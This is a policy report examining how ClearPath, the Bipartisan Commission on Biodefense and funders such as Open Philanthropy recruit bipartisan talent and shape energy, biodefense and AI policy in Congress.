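Jay Faison, a North Carolina businessman who had sold his audio-visual equipment company, founded ClearPath in 2014. In an essay, Faison (2016) traced his interest in conservation to hunting and fishing trips with his father, and complained that conservatives had ceded energy and the environment to the left. He considered climate change a problem worth solving, but thought Republicans could support good energy policies without agreeing on what caused it or how serious it was.

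Faison's team chose four areas: nuclear power, hydropower, fossil fuels made cleaner (largely by capturing their carbon dioxide) and innovation, which later included energy storage. He opposed government mandates and criticized big subsidies for wind and solar, which he believed could affordably supply only part of the country's power. "We don't need to agree on climate to agree on conservative clean energy," he said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Republicans learn to love clean energy?* He wanted to make clean energy cheaper without making traditional energy more expensive, so his Republican allies never had to defend anything like a carbon tax.

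Faison did talk about climate to some audiences. Soon after California's deadliest wildfire, in 2018, he opened his *Testimony before the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee* with the growing damage from fires. He argued that emissions growth in developing Asian countries would cancel out even a complete end to American emissions by mid-century. Those countries were unlikely to close new coal plants at the expense of their economies, he said, so the United States should develop cleaner technology and export it. He cited shale gas as a precedent, because decades of federal research and about $10 billion in tax credits had helped make it profitable.

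Innovation framing presents clean energy as a matter of technology, industry and national strength. This table shows how an advocate could describe the same measures with or without this framing. The right-hand column draws on Faison's arguments.

| Measure | As climate policy | As innovation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Faster licensing of new reactors | Replaces coal and gas with carbon-free power | Stops regulation from driving inventors to China |
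| Money for carbon capture | Keeps carbon dioxide out of the air | Gives American firms equipment to sell to countries with new coal plants |
| Quicker renewal of dam licenses | Protects an existing source of carbon-free power | Cuts a process that can take ten years |
| Research on energy storage | Lets wind and solar supply more of the grid | Finds a new use for depleted oil wells |

### Hiring and training Republicans

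ClearPath hired people Republican offices already knew. When it opened a Washington office, it put the former staff director of a Senate committee in charge (ClearPath, 2016). Its advisers included a Republican pollster and former directors of the party's committees for electing governors and House members. It later added technical staff, including a former ExxonMobil engineer who worked on carbon capture. In July 2026 it hired Scott Prutting, a former Trump administration official, to lead its work on permits for energy projects (Cama, 2026, *Clean energy group hires permitting leader*).

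In March 2024 ClearPath also began a formal fellowship that places people in congressional offices and committees for a year. ClearPath (2024) justified the program with the Washington saying that "people are policy" and described a significant talent gap among conservative staff. Steiner and Faught (2024), who ran the program, wanted to spare busy offices the work of finding and vetting candidates. In *Conservative clean energy group launches Congress fellowship program*, Cama (2024) reported that five current and former fellows were working on Capitol Hill at the launch and that ClearPath hoped to have 15 by the end of the year.

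This program is the most direct attempt to produce policy talent in any of the cases so far, but ClearPath's program page has only testimonials, with no figures on how many fellows stayed in energy policy. At least one joined ClearPath's own government affairs team. ClearPath originally called the program the Conservative Climate Leadership Program but has since dropped "Climate" from the name.

ClearPath runs an energy academy with site visits for current congressional staff. On one trip, eight Senate aides toured a nuclear plant, a national laboratory and a fusion company in Washington State, according to a ClearPath Action newsletter.

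ClearPath's campaign arm, which supports friendly politicians, spent nearly $4.4 million in the 2016 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *Clearpath Action, Inc*. ClearPath Action Fund reports that 13 of the 15 Republicans it endorsed in 2020 won. Sitting members of Congress usually win anyway, so the record is weak evidence that the advertisements worked, but they may still have earned ClearPath some goodwill. The fund began advertising for Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska in November 2021, less than a year after she steered a major energy law through Congress.

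The American Conservation Coalition instead organizes young conservatives as members. It can show politicians that some of their future voters care about the environment, while ClearPath can help an aide write a tax credit. The two groups shared an event on the sidelines of the 2024 Republican convention, according to ClearPath Action's *The Rundown* (2024). A youth organization may attract people before they have chosen a career, but it needs something like ClearPath's fellowship to get them into policy jobs.

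### Where its people went

Rich Powell worked on energy at the consulting firm McKinsey before joining ClearPath, according to InfluenceWatch, and became its chief executive. His time there led to a job that depends less on which party is in power. In 2024 he left to run the Clean Energy Buyers Association, a trade group for companies that buy clean energy. His successor at ClearPath, Jeremy Harrell, had advised Republicans in Congress for more than a decade before joining the group in 2017, according to his biography at Resources for the Future, an environmental research institute. He therefore brought his Republican contacts with him.

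Alex Fitzsimmons worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, then became a senior director at ClearPath. He returned to the department in 2025 as chief of staff to Energy Secretary Chris Wright and later served as acting under secretary, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University.

Emails published by ToxicDocs, an archive of official and corporate documents, show how useful such a connection can be. In February 2025 Harrell asked Fitzsimmons for a meeting with Wright. Fitzsimmons replied the same day, brought in the secretary's schedulers and offered to talk in the meantime. In March Harrell introduced Fitzsimmons, describing him as a friend and former colleague, to the policy chief of Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's climate organization. But Wright was too busy to see Harrell at an energy conference that month, and his office suggested trying again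 in April.

### Who deserves credit for the Energy Act of 2020?

ClearPath claims to have worked with hundreds of members of Congress on "the most significant energy laws of our generation." Its best example is the Energy Act of 2020, which expanded federal research on advanced nuclear power, energy storage, carbon capture and geothermal energy. The Act also authorized large demonstration projects, though an authorization only permits Congress to provide money later.

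Both parties described the law in terms of innovation. The office of Sen. Manchin, the committee's senior Democrat, praised its focus on "innovation, rather than elimination." The same document mentioned greenhouse gases and global competitiveness in a single sentence, as did Sen. Murkowski's office. A headline in ClearPath's collection of press coverage described the package as the biggest thing Congress had done about climate change in years.

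ClearPath's strongest claim to credit rests on Spencer Nelson, who worked there for four years and built its nuclear and innovation programs. In June 2019, Murkowski hired him onto the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee staff to work on energy innovation (*Murkowski Welcomes New Hires and Summer Interns to Committee Staff*, 2019). He returned to ClearPath a month after the Act became law. ClearPath (2021) then described him as the lead negotiator and "largely the pen" for the committee's Republican majority.

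Other accounts give ClearPath a smaller part. Viola, McDonald and colleagues (2021), at the law firm Holland & Knight, called the Act the culmination of more than five years' work led by Murkowski and Manchin. Murkowski's office traced it to bills from the two previous Congresses, before Nelson joined the committee. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, lists the law among its own successes in *Energy Team Wins Since 2020* (2023). Congress also left out a proposed tax credit for energy storage, one of ClearPath's favored technologies, according to E&E News' *13 ways the massive omnibus hits energy*.

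A serious energy bill would therefore probably have existed without ClearPath. Nelson's career is better evidence that the group can develop talent, because a Republican chair trusted him with major legislation that he had to negotiate with Democrats.

### Which tax credits survived in 2025?

The 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, was a harder test. President Trump had promised to end the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits, and Republicans passed the bill through a budget procedure that required no Democratic votes. Some observers told Brugger and Picon that the groups that had helped pass the 2022 law were poorly placed to defend it to Republicans (*Moderates promised to protect green credits. They folded*, 2025).

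This table combines the deadlines in EY's *Final reconciliation legislation modifies some IRA energy credits, repeals others* (2025) with the list of surviving credits in a ClearPath Action newsletter (2025).

| Technology | Result |
|---|---|
| Advanced nuclear, geothermal, hydropower and storage | Credits continue into the early 2030s |
| Carbon capture | Credit continues, with equal rates for storing carbon dioxide and for using it, including to extract oil |
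| Wind and solar power | Projects had to begin construction before July 5, 2026, or must enter service before 2028 |
| Wind turbine components | Manufacturing credit ends after 2027 |
| Electric vehicles | Credits ended on September 30, 2025 |

The tax credits that survived closely match ClearPath's priorities. In May 2025, the House voted to let new nuclear projects claim credits only if they began construction by the end of 2028. Harrell told Axios (2025) that most new reactors weren't expected to move forward until the early 2030s. In June, the Senate Finance Committee proposed credits for nuclear and geothermal projects that start as late as 2035, Axios reported. ClearPath Action Fund listed Mike Crapo, the committee's chairman, among the politicians it endorsed, along with Dan Newhouse, who led the push for nuclear credits in the House.

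But nuclear power had more powerful supporters. Wright joined a meeting of House Republicans by phone before they improved the terms for nuclear, according to the Washington Examiner's *Final House GOP megabill accelerates clean energy cuts, with relief for nuclear*. He also argued publicly for nuclear and geothermal credits. His chief of staff, a former ClearPath director, may have helped, but Wright was already enthusiastic about nuclear power. Crapo's home state, Idaho, has a national laboratory that specializes in it. Another conservative group, the Foundation for American Innovation, made the same case in *House Republicans Are About to Wreck Trump's Nuclear-Powered Dream*.

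The House also spared biofuels, which weren't among the technologies Faison chose, and Brugger and Picon attribute both exceptions to long-standing Republican support. *Lobbyists spent millions to save green energy. Wins were few* (Cama and Brugger, 2025), a review of the lobbying, doesn't mention ClearPath. It quotes a consultant who thought nuclear, biofuel and solar manufacturing companies did better after sending their chief executives to the Capitol. ClearPath's staff may have influenced details such as construction deadlines, but nuclear power would probably have kept much of its support without them.

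### Why the same language didn't save wind and solar

Wind and solar companies also tried to sound like Republicans by talking about jobs and energy security, and the solar industry's main trade group handed out stickers with Trump's slogan about American "energy dominance." The American Clean Power Association spent a record $3.8 million on lobbying in three months, more than six times its spending in the same period a year earlier. Republicans still ended most of the credits. As in the experiment on solar geoengineering, changing the wording did little against strong party cues. ClearPath probably gained more from its choice of technologies than from its vocabulary.

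A few Republican senators did soften the final terms. Murkowski, John Curtis of Utah, and Chuck Grassley and Joni Ernst of Iowa helped remove a proposed tax on wind and solar projects. Local interests explain much of their effort. Fortune (2025) noted that Iowa is a leading producer of wind power and that Murkowski values renewable energy for Alaska's isolated communities.

According to Corporate Knights, the clean-energy entrepreneur Tom Matzzie concluded that the industry had failed because nobody in Congress was afraid of it. The super PAC he chairs, the Invest in Tomorrow Coalition, now campaigns against clean energy's opponents. Roberts (2026), in *The PAC taking out clean energy opponents*, reported that it had won all six 2026 primaries it entered and was spending at least $15 million against seven Republican House candidates. The campaign would create the organized threat that Teles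 thinks a party position needs to last. But the primary wins don't yet show that the remaining Republicans will vote differently, and the campaign doesn't train people who could advise them.

### Did ClearPath give up too much?

Critics think ClearPath gets access by ignoring the measures that would cut emissions most. In 2018 Mother Jones objected that ClearPath's campaign money rewarded party loyalty. One recipient was Senator Dean Heller of Nevada, who had said the human effect on the climate was "up for debate." A ClearPath spokesman replied that Heller had led on energy storage and that ClearPath was a "clean energy, not a climate, organization."

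The 2025 law makes this criticism more serious. Princeton researchers estimated that it would increase emissions by about 190 million metric tons a year and reduce investment in electricity and clean fuels by $500 billion by 2035, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025). ClearPath Action's newsletter emphasized the credits that survived. A group that judges laws by their support for new technology can count this one as a partial success even if emissions rise.

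David Hart, an energy policy researcher, gives the best reply in *A Year Later, Trump's Big Beautiful Bill Act Has a Clean Tech*. Wind and solar are mature, so building more of them in the United States barely changes their price elsewhere. Geothermal plants, advanced reactors and long-duration storage are still expensive. If American subsidies help companies learn to build them cheaply, poorer countries may adopt them too, as happened with solar panels. Hart therefore thinks the credits Congress kept could reduce global emissions more than the ones it eliminated.

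The Inflation Reduction Act had supported both groups of technologies, so even if he is right, his argument doesn't show that cutting the wind and solar credits helped. ClearPath has a better political defense, which is that much richer lobbies failed to save those credits. ClearPath's support would probably not have changed the outcome, and it might have made Republicans less willing to listen on nuclear power.

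Hart's case also depends on companies building the new plants. Fervo, a geothermal company, raised billions of dollars in a stock offering in May 2026 and appears to be preparing to build 80 to 100 commercial-scale plants. Companies have made less use of the protection for nuclear power. Utilities and energy buyers remain hesitant to build expensive reactors, and the 2022 incentives for reactors have so far attracted no takers, according to E&E News' *DOE wants Congress to boost a nuclear tax credit*.

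## How does the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recruit and use people from both parties?

The commission recruits former officials whom their own parties already respect, including several who supported its work while they were in Congress. The commissioners question experts in public, agree on recommendations and present them to Congress and the White House, while a small staff does much of the research and drafting. Several of its people later took senior government jobs under presidents of both parties, but nearly all had established careers before they joined. Its clearest policy success is a law requiring a national biodefense strategy, but the law did not prevent the failures of 2020.

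### Commissioners, advisers and staff

The commission began in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. Its members wrote in *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015) that they had given themselves the task "without a commission from Congress or the President." The panel later took its present name, and since September 2025 it has been part of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank in Washington.

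Tom Ridge, a Republican, has co-chaired the commission from the beginning. His first co-chair was Joe Lieberman, a former senator from Connecticut. The panel's launch announcement, *Bipartisan Panel States Nation in Need of Centralized Leadership and Major Reform* (2015), listed him as an independent. Lieberman was an unusual choice to represent the Democratic side because, although he had been the party's candidate for vice president in 2000, he endorsed a Republican for president in 2008. Donna Shalala, a more conventional Democrat and a member from the start, became co-chair after Lieberman died in 2024.

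The other original members were Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate; James Greenwood, a former Republican congressman who ran the biotechnology industry's trade association; and Kenneth Wainstein, George W. Bush's former homeland security adviser. Some members had personal reasons to join. Daschle was a target of the 2001 anthrax letters, as the commission's director, Asha George, reminded Congress (George, 2019). Ridge told Government Technology that he valued the chance to work with Lieberman and wanted to help solve a problem that still bothered him.

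By May 2026 the commission had ten members. Five had been Republican politicians or Bush appointees, and five had been Democratic politicians or appointees. Seven of the ten had served in Congress.

Ex officio members are expert advisers who attend meetings without a commissioner's seat. The commission had seven in 2015, including three veterinarians, a scholar of terrorism and Lewis Libby, once Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff. They bring scientific and government experience that former politicians usually lack. The paid staff has always been small, with three people in 2016 and four in 2026.

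According to Open Philanthropy, an early funder, the former officials on the first panel questioned the speakers and developed the recommendations, while ex officio members added expertise and staff drafted the report. The former officials therefore had the final say, but they met for only a few days, so the staff probably had considerable influence over what reached them.

### What the money bought

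The panel expected its first phase to cost about $570,000. The largest item was $196,000 for honoraria, or speaking and attendance fees. At roughly $8,000 to $10,000 per person per event, that was about enough to bring six panelists to four meetings. The panel also budgeted $104,000 for public relations firms and $102,500 for staff salaries, about half the amount for honoraria.

This makes sense if the main purpose was to get attention for a report, because a former Senate majority leader can get a meeting that a staff scientist can't. But it is an expensive way to develop expertise. The balance changed in the second phase. Open Philanthropy recorded that phase's budget as 49 percent for salaries, 17 percent for honoraria and 16 percent for communications.

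### From a public meeting to a congressional hearing

The first four meetings, each a day long, covered the nature of the threat, prevention, detection, and response. They resembled congressional hearings, with groups of experts giving presentations and the panelists questioning them in front of an audience drawn largely from the biodefense community. The resulting report made 33 recommendations, divided into 87 action items, and the panel thought the government could complete all of them within five years.

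On October 28, 2015, the day the panel released the report, Lieberman and Ridge testified before the Senate committee that Lieberman had once chaired. In December, they and the committee's senior Republican and Democrat met Vice President Joe Biden. The following February, Shalala, a Democrat, and Greenwood, a Republican, testified to a House subcommittee about outbreaks and laboratory accidents.

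The commission also does work that busy congressional offices would otherwise have to do themselves. Its 2015 report listed possible hearings and the committees that could hold them. Its *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024) supplied topics and questions for further hearings. Its report on toxins, *Promote the Antidote* (2026), specifies which laws Congress should amend, which officials should act and which committees should receive the results.

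At least three members of Congress who supported the commission early on became commissioners after leaving office. According to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense's own account of its first years, Susan Brooks, an Indiana Republican, met Wainstein in February 2016 to discuss possible legislation. A few weeks earlier, she and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, had cited the panel in a letter asking colleagues to support a public health bill. Fred Upton, a Michigan Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, cited it that March in an article about the Zika virus.

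This is a sensible way to recruit, because the commission had already seen how these politicians behaved when they had votes to cast and other demands on their time. The politicians also brought their own connections. The Ford School of Public Policy's *National biodefense leaders call for coordination and stable public health support* (2026) describes how Upton brought the commission to his old university in April 2026 for a public meeting and a tour of its laboratories.

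### In and out of government

Five careers show how people have moved between the commission and government.

| Person | Role at the commission | Earlier government work | Later government work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Kadlec | Founding staff director | Biodefense adviser in the Bush White House | Senate Intelligence Committee aide; assistant health secretary for preparedness under Trump |
| Lisa Monaco | Commissioner | Obama's homeland security adviser | Deputy attorney general under Biden |
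| Kenneth Wainstein | Commissioner, with a break | Bush's homeland security adviser | Intelligence chief at the Department of Homeland Security under Biden |
| Gerald Parker | Ex officio member | Biodefense posts in the health and defense departments | White House biosecurity director under Trump |
| Raj Panjabi | Ex officio member, then commissioner | Biden's White House biodefense director | None so far |

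Parker and Panjabi are the most interesting pair for anyone trying to recruit talent from both parties. Both were ex officio members when the commission published *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024). After Trump won that year's election, Parker took a job much like the one Panjabi had held under Biden. Two specialists had thus been advising the commission, one acceptable to each party for this kind of post. But Parker left the White House after only a few months, so having a trusted candidate did not keep the position filled.

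Wainstein is the clearest example of trust across party lines, since Biden appointed him even though he had worked closely with Bush. But both he and Monaco had long careers as prosecutors and national security lawyers, and their new jobs were mainly about intelligence and law enforcement. Biden would probably have considered them even if they had never served on the commission.

Open Philanthropy had become interested in the panel partly because people spoke well of Kadlec, and it listed his move to the Senate among the risks to its grant. Losing a director this way is a setback for publishing a report, but it's a success if the project aims to get experts into government.

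### Does the commission make new experts?

The commission mostly uses people with established careers. Panjabi had already coordinated the US government's malaria program and run biodefense policy at the White House when he became a commissioner in February 2026, though Shalala called him "one of our next generation leaders," according to the Atlantic Council (2026). The commission's reports describe no fellowship like ClearPath's, and its 2015 report lists a single intern.

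The best evidence of new expertise comes from the staff. Robert Bradley and John O'Brien were a policy associate and a research associate in 2021, and both had become associate directors by 2026. O'Brien also appears to have co-authored a 2020 journal article on the risks of combining AI and biotechnology, a subject the commission made a priority six years later. Two promotions don't amount to much of a training program, but both staff members have worked on biodefense for at least five years under leaders from both parties.

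The commission may be more useful for retaining experts than for developing new ones. Specialists whose party loses power can use it to keep up with the subject and meet counterparts from the other party until a new job opens. Panjabi said he found the commission's work very helpful while he was in the White House, so its reports also reach people in office. He said this in the announcement of his own appointment, though, and nobody seems to have tracked whether serving on the commission affects members' careers.

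### Which recommendations became policy?

The table compares four of the panel's main proposals from 2015 with what presidents and Congress did.

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Put the vice president in charge of biodefense | Obama and Trump both declined, though Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the COVID-19 response |
| Create a White House coordination council | In 2018 Trump instead created a committee that the health secretary led |
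| Write a national biodefense strategy | Congress required one in December 2016, and the White House issued versions in 2018 and 2022 |
| Unify biodefense budgeting | Officials delivered a first survey of programs and spending to the White House in late 2020 |

The national biodefense strategy is the commission's strongest claim to influence. In February 2016 Wainstein and Parker testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee, whose chairman said their panel's findings would be important to the subcommittee's review of military biodefense for 2017, according to the U.S. House of Representatives hearing record. The House version of that year's defense bill then included language on a strategy and a coordination council. A separate bill, the *National Biodefense Strategy Act of 2016* (2016), stalled after reaching the Senate calendar, according to ProPublica's database. But the strategy requirement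 became law as section 1086 of the annual defense act, whose text appears in Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017).

Most of the people who credited the panel had some connection to it. Open Philanthropy thought it reasonable to attribute the language to the panel, but said similar legislation might have appeared anyway. The Hill's *Congress needs to act now to prevent another biodisaster like anthrax, Zika* (2017) described the provision as implementing a major panel recommendation, but KFF's entry of the same title identifies one of the article's two authors as Ellen Carlin, who had been the panel's co-director.

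GAO, Congress's audit office, had also called for a biodefense strategy and permanent leadership. According to the panel's *Incremental progress not enough to handle biological emergencies let alone catastrophic events*, Lieberman described the recommendations President Obama's science advisers made in November 2016 as consistent with the panel's or the same. The panel probably helped get an existing idea into a bill that was almost certain to pass, which is useful but a smaller contribution than inventing the policy.

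Some of the panel's other claims about its impact are much weaker. It counts 129,462,196 "media impressions" from one press conference, and it lists increases in the 2016 budget for buying drugs and vaccines against biological threats. The president requested his 2016 budget in February 2015, before the panel had finished its meetings, so the panel's report can't have caused that request.

### A strategy without anyone in charge

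The 2018 strategy did not fix the problem that the commission had considered most serious, the lack of a leader with authority over every department. Trump's order gave the job to the health secretary, who passed much of it to Kadlec, the assistant secretary for preparedness and the commission's founding staff director. Kadlec was therefore in charge of an arrangement that the commission thought could not work, because one department can't give orders to another.

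GAO, an independent auditor, found much the same weakness in February 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading. Its *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) reported that agencies had no clear process for making joint decisions and did not know who would enforce them. HSToday's *National Biodefense Strategy hampered by muddled roles and responsibilities, GAO finds* reported that Lieberman called the strategy itself "a good document" but complained that officials were carrying it out too slowly.

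*Biodefense in Crisis* (2021), which the commission published a year into the pandemic, assessed the government's progress on the 87 action items from 2015. The commission had set a five-year deadline for them, but it found that the government had completed only 3. The government had taken some action on 56 and none on 22, and had acted on the remaining 6 only as emergency measures against COVID-19.

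The commissioners wrote that the pandemic had proved them right and that the country would have been much better prepared if it had followed their advice. The first claim is fair, since they had warned specifically about poor coordination, but the second, though plausible, can't be tested. They acknowledged that nobody will ever know how fully implementing the strategy would have changed the response in 2020.

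The 2022 strategy moved leadership to the White House, as the commission had long urged, although by then the pandemic had shown the need for this more clearly than any report could. One drawback was that the new strategy abolished the team responsible for two of GAO's four recommendations about the 2018 arrangements, so GAO closed them as no longer valid. It closed a third on similar grounds after the health department failed to produce the plan GAO wanted. In March 2023, GAO's *Biodefense* (2023) reported that 21 of the agency's 29 biodefense recommendations had still not been implemented.

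White House staffing has been even less stable. The Obama administration eliminated its senior biodefense post after the 2009 flu pandemic, then created a new office when Ebola arrived. Trump's first administration closed that office, and Biden's brought it back. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* again called on the president to restore White House biodefense capacity.

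Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024) quotes the commission's latest blueprint on the cycle of "panic and neglect" in biodefense. The commission's bipartisan membership hasn't ended this cycle, perhaps because partisan disagreement was never the main obstacle. Open Philanthropy described the panel's 33 recommendations as largely uncontroversial. The former officials who proposed a biodefense strategy mostly faced indifference, rather than the organized opposition that met those who proposed a carbon tax. That makes it easier for Republicans and Democrats to sign the same report. But the policy has no anchor, in Teles's terms, because no large group of voters or donors punishes a president for closing a biodefense office.

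### Why did an earlier bipartisan report change so little?

Like the panel, an earlier bipartisan commission that Congress created on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) said that the country was unprepared for a biological attack. It gave the government an "F" for its ability to respond to such an attack. Jim Talent, a former Republican senator who helped lead that commission, recalled the grade in testimony to the House (Talent (2015)).

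After the commission finished its work, its leaders continued through a nonprofit, the WMD Center. The center's *Bio-Response Report Card* (2011) concluded that the United States had improved its response to small attacks but could not protect people from large ones, according to CIDRAP's *Biodefense report card says US still unprepared* (2011). Open Philanthropy later found little sign that the report had changed policy.

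People who had worked on the Blue Ribbon panel told Open Philanthropy that they expected to do better than the WMD Center because they were more cooperative. They would offer advice and propose better policies, whereas the Center had concentrated on flaws. This may have helped, because officials are more likely to meet with someone who brings draft solutions than a failing grade. But the panel also started work just as Ebola reached the United States, and its staff could keep pressing the same recommendations year after year. Two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations. The commission has since published critical scorecards, so it evidently didn't regard grading the government as a mistake.

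Both groups had respected members from both parties, and the earlier one began with a mandate from Congress, so neither bipartisanship nor official status was enough to change policy.

### Artificial intelligence as a biodefense problem

In 2021 the commission proposed an "Apollo Program for Biodefense," a long-term effort to develop 15 kinds of technology against biological threats. In July 2026, after a public meeting in June with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the commission added artificial intelligence. This was the first addition to the list, according to HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort*.

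The commission again held a day of panels and published its conclusions about a month later. The agenda in the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026) listed four panels. In the first two, AI developers and evaluators would discuss how models might help someone make a biological weapon, and security experts would consider how enemies might use the models. The other two were to cover defenses beyond screening DNA orders, and whether outsiders can see enough of the computing systems behind AI models to judge the risks.

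Those conclusions appear in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). The commission cites trials in which people with modest scientific training produced much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons with access to an advanced AI model. It also cites research in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that most commercial DNA screening failed to detect them. It argues that AI could also help defenders spot unusual outbreaks, design drugs faster and trace a pathogen's origin.

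The commission asks for the kinds of measures that both parties have usually accepted from it. It points out that no federal rule requires AI developers to test their models for biological risks before release. But its list of priorities calls for investment in testing facilities, disease surveillance and better DNA screening, and does not ask Congress to create such a rule. Former officials from both parties can probably agree more easily on spending on research than on regulating AI companies.

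Political conditions may now be favorable. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that growing fears about AI have led the administration to revive biosecurity work, years after it cut the departments involved. There is no evidence that the commission caused this, and a revival driven by fear could fade as earlier ones did.

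The commission also wants the country to have experts trained in both AI and biodefense before a crisis. Its brief doesn't propose a training program or suggest who should run one.

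## Does it matter who pays?

The source of funding matters most when a cause has opponents who want to discredit it. Conservative donors helped prison reform and clean energy look like conservative projects. But an outside foundation also paid for part of the conservative campaign on prisons, apparently without doing it much harm. In AI policy, writers on the right now attack one group after another because of who funds it. Much of what they report about the money is accurate, but they have less evidence for their conclusion that bipartisan support for AI regulation is fake.

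### What audiences infer from money

Legislators can rarely check an unfamiliar argument themselves, so they ask why someone is making it. Funder identity, meaning who pays for a group and what audiences infer from that, gives them a quick answer. If a conservative oilman pays, he in effect vouches for the argument, and Republicans can assume that conservatives believe it. If the donor gives to Democrats, Republicans may assume that the speaker was hired to make the argument, even if the speaker held the same view for years before the grant.

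Experimental support for this is thin. The experiments on party cues described earlier varied who was speaking or which party agreed, but not who was paying. Benegal and Scruggs suggested that dissent persuades people partly because it is risky. If so, a grant might weaken the effect by giving the speaker something to gain, but they didn't test this. The closest result comes from the chatbot study, in which people resisted corrections more when they had reason to suspect political bias. The rest of the evidence comes from case histories, which always differ in other ways besides the donor.

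### Donors to prison reform and clean energy

Tim Dunn, the oilman whose money created the Texas Public Policy Foundation's crime center, sat on the foundation's board, which gave him more formal power over his grantee than most outside donors have. Conservatives had little reason to worry about that, because they didn't suspect his motives. Heather Schoenfeld's review in the Washington Monthly lists him among the people Charles Colson and Pat Nolan drew into their network, and attributes that network's interest in criminal justice to the Christian belief in second chances.

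The Koch network similarly reassured small-government conservatives during the fight over the First Step Act, while George Soros's foundations supported reform from the left. Each side could therefore point to its own backer.

The Pew Charitable Trusts is a harder case. Besides helping to supply analysts to states, Pew funded conservative advocates and helped plan how to spread their message. Schoenfeld describes this as behind-the-scenes work to create "political space" for reform. The work resembles what critics of AI groups now call astroturf, a paid campaign that poses as a spontaneous one.

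Pew's money doesn't seem to have discredited Right on Crime, perhaps because Nolan had begun recruiting conservatives years before Pew set up its project in 2007. Few people had a reason to make the funding an issue, because no core Republican group defended long sentences.

In clean energy, Jay Faison used the $175 million from the sale of his company to start ClearPath, according to InfluenceWatch's *Jay Faison*. He had supported Jeb Bush and Lindsey Graham at different points in the 2016 presidential race, and said that working in real estate had shown him "how crazy environmentalists can be," so opponents could hardly call his group a Democratic front. But a conservative donor wasn't enough to make his first effort work. He ran a social media campaign to make Republicans worry about climate change, and later called it a waste of time and money.

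Conservative groups that rely on liberal foundations are more exposed. In 2021, Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates donors, proposed a fairly generous test, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). He saw nothing inherently wrong with a conservative group taking liberal money or departing from conservative orthodoxy, but he became suspicious when "nominal conservatives" moved left as the money arrived. The test is whether the belief came before the grant, and Nolan's clearly did.

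The carbon dividend campaign had a different problem. The presence of oil companies among the Climate Leadership Council's founding members suggested that big business could accept a carbon tax. But environmentalists could suspect that the companies mainly wanted the original plan's protection from climate lawsuits, and anti-tax conservatives had no reason to treat an oil company as an authority on conservatism. Those conservatives would have fought the tax whoever paid for the campaign, so it's impossible to say how many votes it lost because of the companies' support, if any.

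### From industry money to Open Philanthropy

All of the biodefense panel's early money came from the biodefense industry, which could profit if the government followed the panel's advice. By early February 2015 the panel had raised only about $125,000, less than a quarter of its budget, and it delayed its third meeting. Open Philanthropy then gave the panel $300,000. It guessed that the panel would otherwise have canceled its last two meetings and published a limited report.

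Open Philanthropy funded the panel accepting that it might not like the result, and thought it possible, though unlikely, that it would actively oppose some of the recommendations. It cared about people everywhere and worried most about pandemics, while the panel was concerned with defending the United States, including against weapons such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person.

It kept paying anyway. This table combines Open Philanthropy's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense* with Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense*.

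| Date | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | $300,000 | First grant |
| 2017 | $500,000 | Addition to an August 2016 grant |
| January 2018 | $2,588,162 | Two years |
| February 2020 | $2,970,000 | Two grants |
| 2021 | $1,350,000 | One grant |
| 2022 | $5,200,000 | Two years |
| 2025 | $4,600,000 | Two grants over two years |

These grants total about $17.5 million, excluding the August 2016 grant. The commission has therefore depended heavily on a donor that many conservatives now distrust, but it seems to have attracted little of the criticism that AI groups face. This may be because it had chosen its members, including Republicans with long records, before Open Philanthropy began funding it, and because it has mostly asked the government to organize itself better and spend more, which threatens no large industry. If so, a donor's reputation hurts a group most when the group's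 proposals have already made enemies.

### The Horizon controversy

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for technology specialists to work as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and had set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators, two of them Republicans, to develop AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

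Politico stressed the funder's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz answered he would put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and a spokesman said the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares.

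Most of the critics Politico quoted were not conservatives. Two computer scientists feared that talk of future catastrophes would distract Congress from present harms such as biased software. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

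Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the program doesn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 complicates the reply about screening. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the program valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. The early program therefore probably welcomed people who cared about the funder's subject, which is a fair concern for critics who think that subject gets too much attention. The document isn't evidence that Horizon selected people by party.

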